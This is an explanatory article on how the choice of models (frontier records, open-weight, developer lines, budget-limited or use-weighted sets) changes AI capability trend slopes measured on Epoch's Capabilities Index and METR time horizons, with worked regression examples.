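# Frontier models or all models: choosing the data for AI capability trends

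## What a capability trend is, and which models can go into it

A capability trend summarises how fast AI systems have improved. An analyst collects scores for a set of models, plots them against release dates and fits a line to the points. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, which people use to compare periods, look for acceleration or estimate what next year's models will be able to do.

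The rate of a capability trend depends on which models go into it. From one table of scores, with data as of 1 September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gets 14 points a year for record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and 6 points a year for record-setting models of the older kind. The two groups come mostly from different years. The table also includes models that anyone can download, successive models from single companies, and many small models that never held the top score. A line fitted to any of these groups has its own slope.

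### The line

The usual tool is ordinary least squares regression. Write t for a model's release date in years and y for its score. The regression equation is

y = a + b·t + e

The slope, b, is the number of points gained per year. The intercept, a, is the height of the line on the date the analyst sets as zero. The residual, e, is how far a model lies above or below the line. The least-squares fit uses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

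Epoch's line for reasoning records rises from 137.30 on 12 September 2024 to 151.43 on 11 September 2025, or about 14 points in 52 weeks. The line was at roughly 141.0 when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. The model scored 142.67, so its residual is about +1.7. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released eleven months later, scored about one point below the line.

The formula for the slope explains why the choice of models matters so much:

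b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

A model affects the slope more the further its release date is from the average release date. A model released near the middle of the period can be far from the line and hardly change the slope, while one released near either end can change it substantially. This matters most in a short list, such as Epoch's list of reasoning records, which has 13 entries.

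Two kinds of interval go with such a line. A confidence interval on the slope gives the range of rates compatible with the noise in the data. Epoch gets its 90% interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and keeping the middle 90% of the slopes. A prediction interval gives a likely range for the next model's score, so it also allows for the scatter of individual models around the line. For 1 January 2027, Epoch's line gives a score of 169.95, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.23 to 176.37. Neither interval allows for the possibility that the analyst should have fitted a different kind of statistical model.

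### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The vertical axis needs a score that still separates models after several years. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, rarely lasts that long, because new models soon solve nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch maintains a rescaled version with current data as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The core of it is one equation:

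score(m,b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The left side is the result that model m should get on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as the ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. α_b is the benchmark's slope (not the slope of the trend), which sets how sharply results rise around that point.

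Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At ECI 150 the order reverses, and a model should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

A fitting program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predicted results best match the observed ones. Two models need not have been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them by having been tested on some of each. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks; Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any straight-line rise in the scores over time is not a product of the fitting procedure.

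The scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because only the difference C_m − D_b enters the equation. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark slope doesn't change them either. Fixing the scale therefore requires choosing values for two points. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

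So a score of 150 or a slope of 14 means nothing alone, but differences between scores and ratios between slopes are meaningful. The original paper by Ho and colleagues used a different unit and found that the frontier advanced by 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in raw units and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 0.84 that corresponds to 20 points on the present scale. The paper's 0.55 raw units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, close to Epoch's later figure of 14, which is based on different data.

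The program fits everything jointly, so a model's score can shift when other models or benchmarks enter the data, as Epoch AI warns. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, scored 148.75 in an earlier edition of the data, used in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 147.51 in the table of September 2026. Such shifts are small, but they can change the order of models. xAI's Grok 4 was ahead of OpenAI's o3 in the earlier edition (147.42 to 146.76) but behind it in September 2026 (146.91 to 147.06). Anyone who fits a trend should therefore take all the scores from one edition and state its date.

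Each score also has an uncertainty interval, because Epoch infers it from a limited number of noisy results (it requires at least four). *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the error in capability is roughly the noise in the result divided by the steepness of the benchmark's curve at that point. For a result s, the steepness is α_b · s · (1 − s). On ARC-AGI, an error of five percentage points in the result amounts to about 1 ECI point for a model that gets 50%, and about 2.6 points for a model that gets 90%, where the curve is flatter. WeirdML has a shallower curve, so the same error amounts to 2.5 ECI points even for a model that gets 50%.

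The two pinned models have no interval because their scores are fixed, and the other models' intervals describe their position relative to those two. In the September table, the 90% interval for o3, which is near the pinned GPT-5, runs from 145.34 to 148.51. The interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is further from both pinned models, is about twice as wide, from 159.33 to 165.76. Epoch calculated the September intervals by bootstrap. It now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a probability distribution for each model's capability, and reports the mean and the middle 90%.

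### The time horizon

The other widely used measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than the human.

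Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve:

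p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve for that model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The equation has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the task, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' results. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

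Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date because the horizons ranged so widely, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is more than 3,000 times as long. On an ordinary axis, every early model would lie flat along the bottom, and the last two or three models would determine the fit. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so steady doubling makes a straight line, and its slope can be converted into a doubling time. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, which means the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

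They also trusted the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks in the suite are unusually easy for machines, the horizons are all overestimated together, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. This argument holds for errors that all models share, but some errors affect models differently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although part of the drop may come from slight differences in which models each figure included.

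A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's measure can describe the same trend. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis" and doubts that either axis measures capability. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, close to METR's figure of 131. The match deserves little weight because METR's figure for models since 2024 is 89 days, the 5-point rule was always rough, and METR's horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

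### The sets of models

A record is a model that scored higher at release than every earlier model in the data. The frontier series is the sequence of records. It can also be drawn as a staircase, called the envelope or running maximum, that shows the highest score reached up to each date. The full population is every released model that the data source has scored, which leaves out some existing models. The open-weight series is the frontier series computed only over models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are available for download. A developer line is the trend through one developer's successive models.

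These sets overlap. All ten models below come from the table of 1 September 2026, so they belong to the full population, and each also belongs to its developer's line.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Record | Open weights | Record among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.19 | yes | no | – |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 128.97 | no | yes | yes |
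| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.67 | yes | no | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.72 | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 137.63 | no | no | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.69 | no | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.00 | yes | no | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 149.97 | no | no | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.48 | yes | no | – |
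| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.02 | no | yes | yes |

DeepSeek-R1 scored three points below o1 when it came out, so a frontier series excludes it, but an open-weight series includes it because it raised the open-weight record by more than six points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also an open-weight model, set no record of any kind because Alibaba had released a better open-weight model eleven days earlier. It counts only in the full population, in a fit to all open-weight models, and in OpenAI's line. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro had beaten both scores six days earlier. Opus 4.5 was still the best model Anthropic had released up to then, so a line through Anthropic's best models would include it.

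Epoch's table labels GPT-4.5 "Non-reasoning SOTA" (state of the art). It did lead that category, but o1 had scored five points higher ten weeks earlier. Collecting every row with "SOTA" in its label will therefore put several models into the frontier series that were never at the frontier. The table also has no column for open weights, so that label has to come from another source.

Companies release models in several sizes, so a trend line for one developer also requires a choice of which sizes to include. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.00, along with GPT-5 mini at 145.91 and GPT-5 nano at 141.11. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano is nearly nine points, or about seven and a half months of progress at the frontier's rate.

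Epoch and METR have mostly fitted their trends to frontier models. Epoch fits its lines to models that were state of the art on release, as did the original paper by Ho and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models and 4 that were near the frontier. This preference also affects which models have scores. In a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch acknowledges that its coverage of smaller models is spottier because it prioritizes frontier models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new task suite. One reason it left models out was that they had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. That is reasonable for estimating the frontier trend, but it means that a line through all of METR's models is still mostly a line through frontier models.

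## Choosing the model set for the question asked

The right set of models depends on the question. Some questions are about the best system in existence, while others are about the system a person is likely to be using. Even a sound trend can give an answer that is off by months or even years if it is fitted to the wrong set.

### Danger thresholds

Suppose a government wants to know when some AI system will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. One such system is enough, so the relevant set is the frontier series. If C_m is the capability of model m and r_m is its release date, the frontier at time t is

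F(t) = max { C_m : r_m ≤ t }

The answer is the first date on which F(t) reaches the threshold. Models below the record don't affect that date.

If an ECI of 150 stands in for the threshold, GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the median score was 149.3 among models released in the first quarter of 2026 and 150.7 among those released in the second. Anyone who followed the median model would therefore have dated the crossing eight to eleven months late.

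Lists of frontier models also have gaps. METR warns that its time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index. Epoch's table has no score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added that month. Both sources usually omit models that companies keep internal, so a model may first cross a capability threshold earlier than either series shows.

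It makes sense to watch the models just below the record as well. METR (2026) puts the error on a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is just below the frontier or 20% above it. The choice of scale also matters, since METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A specialised model can also have a low ECI but be very capable in its own field, so the first system to pass a threshold in biology, for example, may not set a record on a general index.

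### The typical model

The full population is the right set for measuring what a typical model can do, but a plain average of it can mislead because it counts every release once, whether millions of people use it or almost nobody does. In September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of its coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, with scores from 87 to 119. The twelve models in Epoch's table from that month average 119.6. Without the six coding models, the average is 131.7.

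Weighting by use avoids this problem:

U(t) = Σ w_m(t) · C_m

Here w_m(t) is the model's share of all use at time t, and the shares add up to 1. These shares are hard to find. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected archived usage shares from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, but this data leaves out everyone who goes to a developer directly.

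Academic research is one area where someone has counted which models people use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in academic studies stood below the frontier of their day. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", which gave 112,303 candidates. A language model then read each title and abstract and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task. For each paper, the gap is

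gap = F(date of the test) − C(best model the paper tested)

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated, and it widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models that researchers were testing improved by about 8 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. GPT-4o scores about 129, while the record that quarter was between 155 and 159.

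Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap widened under every delay between testing and publication they tried, and on two other capability scales, but its size is much less certain. Of the papers whose full text they could process, only 18.4% gave a test date, and for the rest they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52. This low figure suggests that the 180-day assumption may account for much of the headline gap, though those papers are not a random sample, since medical papers gave dates far more often than coding papers did.

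The frontier series therefore overstates what the models in these studies could do. The opposite error is to read a study of GPT-4o as evidence about the best AI of 2026. This error is easy to make because, by Gringras and Salahshoor's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. They didn't rerun any study on a newer model, so the gap between the tested models and the frontier doesn't show that any particular finding is out of date.

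### Downloadable models

A developer can't take back a model's weights once other people have copied them. Predicting when a capability will be available in a model that can't be withdrawn therefore requires the data series for open-weight models.

Frontier scores are a poor substitute for open-weight scores, even as a guide to pace. Between July 2023 and April 2024, the frontier rose only 1.4 points, from 126.19 (GPT-4) to 127.61 (GPT-4 Turbo). Over the same period, Meta's best downloadable model gained nine points, from 113.57 (Llama 2-70B) to 122.56 (Llama 3-70B). Using the frontier would also give the wrong dates for when open-weight models reached a given score. Gemini 3 Pro passed 152 in November 2025, seven months before the release of GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model to do so.

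Epoch AI's September table lacks open-weight labels, but the table Epoch published with its analysis of how long each model led the index includes them. An analyst can match the two tables by model name.

### One developer's progress

The record passes from one company to another, so the frontier can speed up while a given laboratory slows down. Of the 13 reasoning records in Epoch's table, ten belong to OpenAI, two to Google DeepMind and one to Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose from 134.29 in October 2024 to 162.48 in June 2026, but only its last model, Claude Fable 5, is among the 13 records. We therefore can't tell from the frontier whether Anthropic sped up during that period. That requires a developer line, which should include the company's successive best models, whatever their names.

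O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) instead selected models by product name in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, which argues that making AI safe requires changing the economic system that produces it. To show how fast AI is advancing, they projected its capability to 2030. They took METR's 80% time horizons for models released between February 2019 and November 2025, kept the 10 out of 32 with "gpt" in their names, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gave a doubling time of about seven months. They conclude that if the trend continues, AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

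The ten models represent neither the frontier nor OpenAI's full line of models. Five are versions of GPT-4, counting GPT-4o, and another is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released two days before the much stronger GPT-5. GPT-3 is missing, although METR had measured it too. The filter removed OpenAI's o-series, including o3, and everything from Anthropic and Google, which leaves no model between GPT-4o in May 2024 and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Reasoning models arrived in those fifteen months, so the fit is of little use for judging whether they sped up progress.

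Even so, the selection had little effect on the slope. In their supplement, O'Neill and colleagues fit all 32 models and get a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8. Both sets run from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so they share the endpoints, which influence the slope most.

The choice of period matters far more here. Between the release of GPT-5 and the end of 2030, there is time for about nine doublings at seven months each, or fifteen at the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023. (METR's figure is for the 50% horizon, but it finds the two trends very similar.) The starting point matters as well. Nine doublings would multiply GPT-5's horizon by about 500, but the projected horizon is only 200 times GPT-5's because GPT-5 was already well above the fitted line.

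The GPT-only fit supports the modest historical claim that the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-branded models doubled about every seven months, on average, between 2019 and 2025. The fit to all 32 models is better evidence for claims about AI in general. Neither fit supports the phrase "200 times more capable", because the horizon measures the length of software tasks. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

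### A fixed budget

A school or a small company needs the best model it can afford. If p_m(t) is the price of model m at time t and B is the most the buyer will pay, the series becomes

F_B(t) = max { C_m : r_m ≤ t and p_m(t) ≤ B }

A price cut can bring an old model into this set long after its release, so building the series requires a history of prices. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat their comparison using only models that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic model of the day, but they had no prices from before April 2026. Zhu recovered monthly prices back to February 2024 from archived web pages, and those prices would make such a test possible for part of the period.

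In Zhu's results, prices fall much more slowly when the set contains only models that stay on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, an index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell by about 7% a year, while one that compared all the models on sale, adjusting for capability, fell by about 40%. Sellers usually bring out a better model at a similar price rather than cut the price of an existing one by much, and the first index misses that improvement. The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. It also applies to the price per token (a word or piece of a word), and models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen.

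Most earlier studies tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score. The estimates Zhu reviews range from a fivefold to a nine-hundredfold price drop per year, depending on the score and the period. These rates are relevant to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but they overstate how fast prices fall across the whole market, where many customers pay for better models.

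Limits on size or computing power work the same way. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model scoring over 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, halved in size every 3.3 months between April 2022 and April 2024. This efficiency trend rests on only five models, because few releases set a new minimum size.

Some questions about computing power require counting models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The frontier series gives the date of the first such model, but a regulator also needs to know how many there will be. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that there were about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold were instead always one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training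 run, they would expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to meet it. Their database includes only notable models, such as highly cited or expensive ones, so they regard their median forecasts as closer to a lower bound.

### The frontier as a default

There is a good case for using frontier models unless the question requires a different set. A single system can do serious harm or prove that a task is feasible. A batch of small models, like the one that pulled down the average for September 2024, also doesn't affect the frontier. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risk from autonomous AI, and a list of mostly frontier models suits that purpose.

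The case against using only frontier models is that many of AI's effects depend on models that people can get, can afford and have adopted. Five of the 13 reasoning records belong to OpenAI's "pro" models, costlier versions that do more computation for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above the ordinary GPT-5.5 released on the same day, a gap equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's rate. The researchers in *Frontier Lag* were mostly using models weaker than the record holder, so a forecast that assumed they used that model would predict AI's effect on their work too early.

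Frontier data is therefore a sound default for claims about risk and feasibility, but a poor one for claims about effects that depend on wide use. Forecasting how soon AI will change an occupation involves both kinds of claim. It requires frontier data to estimate when AI will be able to do the work, and a price-limited or use-weighted series to estimate when employers will have AI that can do it.

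| Question | Model set | What the slope means |
|---|---|---|
| When will some system pass a danger threshold? | Frontier series, with a watch on models just below it | Points gained per year by the best released model |
| What can a typical model do? | Full population, weighted by use | Points gained per year by the average model in use, including gains from people switching models |
| When will a capability be free to download? | Open-weight series | Points gained per year by the best downloadable model |
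| Is one laboratory speeding up? | Developer line, across all its product names | That company's own pace; a steeper slope in later years is a speed-up |
| What can a fixed budget buy? | Best model under the price limit at each date | Points gained per year for the same spending |
| How fast is a given capability getting cheaper? | Cheapest model at or above a fixed score at each date | Yearly fall in the lowest price of that capability |
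| How many models will a rule cover? | All models, with their training compute | Growth in the number of models above the threshold |

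## Building a series of record-setting models

The frontier series is usually the right set for questions about the best available system, and an analyst can extract it from a table of scores in four steps:

1. Remove any models that the question rules out.
2. Sort the rest by release date.
3. Take the best score on each date and keep it if it beats every score from earlier dates.
4. Fit a line to the scores that remain.

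Applied to Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, this rule finds 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

| Record | Release | ECI | Gain over previous record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
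| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

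With release dates counted in days from 12 September 2024, the average date is day 358.6 and the average score is 151.22. Multiplying each model's date deviation from the average by its score deviation and adding the products gives 17,553. The squared date deviations add up to 452,049. The slope of the fitted line is the first sum divided by the second, which is 0.0388 points a day, or 14.2 points a year. This matches the 14 that Epoch AI reports.

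The first model in any table counts as a record by default because there are no earlier models to compare it with. Epoch's table begins on 24 February 2023 with four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, so LLaMA-65B, at 109.71, counts as a record until GPT-4 is released 18 days later and scores 126.19. The 16-point jump comes from where the table starts. Epoch avoids it by starting its trend for the older kind of model at GPT-4, which it judges the first frontier model in the data. An analyst who wants only the records since September 2024 should likewise apply the rule to the whole table and then remove the earlier records.

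### Choices in the extraction

A strict rule drops a model that only ties the record. Exact ties are common on a single benchmark, where two models may both solve 41 of 50 problems. Epoch's index has no exact ties among its 13 records, but three of them beat the previous record by less than a point, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Requiring a gain of at least one point removes those three (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) but only lowers the slope from 14.2 to 14.1.

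**Models released on the same day.** A program that goes through the table row by row may count two records on one day. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro came out together, and both beat the previous record. If the program reaches the weaker one first, it keeps both. In the worst case this adds five rows to the list (o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). The slope falls only to 14.0, but the list then depends on the order of the rows. Comparing only each day's best score with earlier days avoids this.

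Many models can think for longer at a higher price, so anyone building a series has to choose which setting's score to use. The results of Ho and colleagues include o3 at high effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and Claude Opus 4 with only 16,000. Using each model's highest-scoring setting tested is reasonable for a frontier series, but the slope then includes any growth in how much computation developers and testers use for each answer.

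OpenAI's "pro" models illustrate how much this matters. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 points above GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro 2.1 above GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3.0 above GPT-5.5. Removing the five pro models lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, the largest change from any choice so far. The analyst has to remove them before extracting the records, so that three ordinary models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) can take their place as records.

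Kwa and colleagues date a model by its developer's first public announcement, while Epoch's table gives release dates. A constant delay between announcement and release would shift the trend line sideways, so the choice affects the slope only if the delay changes. If the delay had grown steadily from zero for o1-mini to 30 days for Claude Fable 5, dating by announcement would shorten the period between them from 635 days to 605 and raise the slope from 14.2 to about 14.9.

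Retired models raise another dating problem. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that the company advertised as equivalent and gave them the originals' release dates. Using the later models' own dates would have made old capabilities appear more recent than they were.

Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and their findings stayed very similar when they varied the cutoff. A higher minimum excludes scores based on little evidence, but it also delays adding new models, which start with few results, so the last few weeks of a table are the least complete.

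The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so some analysts may prefer to track the second- or third-best model. In Epoch's data, the third-best score rose from 130.00 on 12 September 2024 to 158.67 on 9 June 2026. A line fitted to its daily values rises 15.7 points a year, compared with 14.7 for the same fit to the best score. The third-best score rose faster mainly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, still held third place when reasoning models first appeared.

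A high quantile of all the models released in each month or quarter is another substitute, but it depends on how many weak models come out. The 75th percentile for the twelve models released in September 2024 is 130.9. Without Alibaba's six small coding models it is 135.0, although the top scores are the same. The 90th percentile changes much less, from 135.5 to 136.2. Releasing more weak models can't lower the third-best score.

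### Which models METR measures

Epoch collects many of its scores from other organisations, but METR has to run each model on its own tasks. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that will give the model its tools. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, about a thousand runs in all, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

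METR is selective because of this cost. It puts risk evaluations first, but it also tries to cover notable releases and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. Of the 33 models with horizons on its original suite, 17 were state of the art at release. On the enlarged suite, METR counts 11 of 14.

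METR's trend also leaves out any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) followed this rule in *The Customer Is the Builder*, where they refitted the trend to METR's frontier models released since 2023 and got a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. Their fit therefore excludes the longest published horizon, 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026.

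Leaving out unreliable values is sensible, but it could hide a late speed-up from the slope, because the rule keeps a new model that falls short of 16 hours and drops one that jumps past it. Harder tasks would fix this. Until METR has them, an analyst can report the excluded models as "above 16 hours" beside the fitted line.

An online critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier, and that this helps produce the smooth exponential trend almost by construction. The claim about selection is too strong. Nearly half of the models on the original suite were not state of the art, and METR has published horizons for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models as well as gpt-oss-120b. The critique also attributes the trend to the logistic curve METR uses to calculate horizons. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied with a quick refit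 using a different curve and still found an exponential trend. The employee attributes this to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate.

Selection does limit what we can learn from METR's data. Without measurements of the weaker models, nobody can fit a trend to them, work out how far behind the frontier they are, or check a guess that a skipped model would have fallen short. The recent models without a horizon in May 2026 included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.7 and a test version of Grok 4.3 were below the record when they came out, so the frontier series probably lost no records by leaving them out. GPT-5.5 was slightly above the previous record even without its Pro version, so METR's series may be missing a record.

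### Four ways to turn releases into a series

With the models chosen, the analyst still has to decide what counts as one observation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways:

- **One point per record.** Each record counts once. Both Epoch and METR have used this as their default.
- **Mainline named releases.** The series takes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and leaves out minor variants.
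- **Daily maximum.** Every day counts once, at the highest score reached by then, so the series is a staircase.
- **Daily interpolation.** Every day counts once, but the score rises in a straight line from each record to the next.

Epoch found that its broad conclusions about acceleration held under all four. They do give somewhat different slopes for the period from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5:

| Construction | Values in the fit | Points per year | Effect of frequent releases |
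|---|---|---|---|
| One point per record | 13 | 14.2 | Busy periods count for more |
| Mainline named releases | 18 | 12.7 | Busy periods count for more |
| Daily maximum | 636 | 14.7 | Shorter waits make the staircase steeper |
| Daily interpolation | 636 | 13.9 | None, since each day counts once |

The figure for named releases depends on what "mainline" means. Here it covers o1, o3 and the ordinary versions of GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 from OpenAI; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro from Google. GPT-4.1 arguably belongs too, since it has its own version number and Epoch's September analysis, for simplicity, treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. But it scored nearly ten points below o3, which came out two days later. Adding this one model raises the slope from 12.7 to 13.6, so the analyst should publish the list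 of models used.

When each record counts once, a period with many records has more influence on the line. The first 200 days of the series, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, contain three of the 13 points. The last 203 days, from Gemini 3 Pro onwards, contain six, so a day in the later period has about twice the weight. This hardly changes the slope because the points from both periods lie close to the same line.

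The weighting matters more when the pace changes. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023. Four models then set new records within 112 days, the last being Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. If each record counts as one observation, GPT-4's 352 days contribute only one, and the slope for the whole period is 2.3 points a year. Interpolation gives 1.9 and the daily maximum gives 1.4. All three slopes come from the same five models, but the highest is more than one and a half times the lowest.

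The daily maximum has its own bias, which is to overstate the rate of progress when releases become more frequent. It stays flat between records, so on average it is about half a step below a line that joins them, and the gap is larger when the waits are longer. The first two waits in the reasoning series lasted about 100 days each, while the last five averaged about 40. The gap was therefore larger at the start than at the end, which makes the fitted trend steeper. This is why the daily maximum gives 14.7 points a year and interpolation gives 13.9. Epoch introduced interpolation to stop a faster release schedule from looking like faster progress.

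The 636 values in each daily series come from the same 13 models, so they are not independent, and the standard error from an ordinary regression will be far too small. Refitting the line after leaving out whole models or long blocks of days gives a better picture of the uncertainty.

One point per record is adequate for showing how much better each new record has been, and it is easy to check. Interpolation is better for comparing periods with different release schedules. The daily maximum is better for showing what was available on a given day, because interpolation fills the time between records with scores that no available model had yet reached.

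### Quiet stretches

A records-only fit doesn't change while the record stands. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026, and none of the 20 later releases in Epoch's table beat it. By 27 August, Epoch's line had risen to 165.0, but the best score was still 162.5. The fitted rate was 14 points a year, the same as on the day Fable 5 came out.

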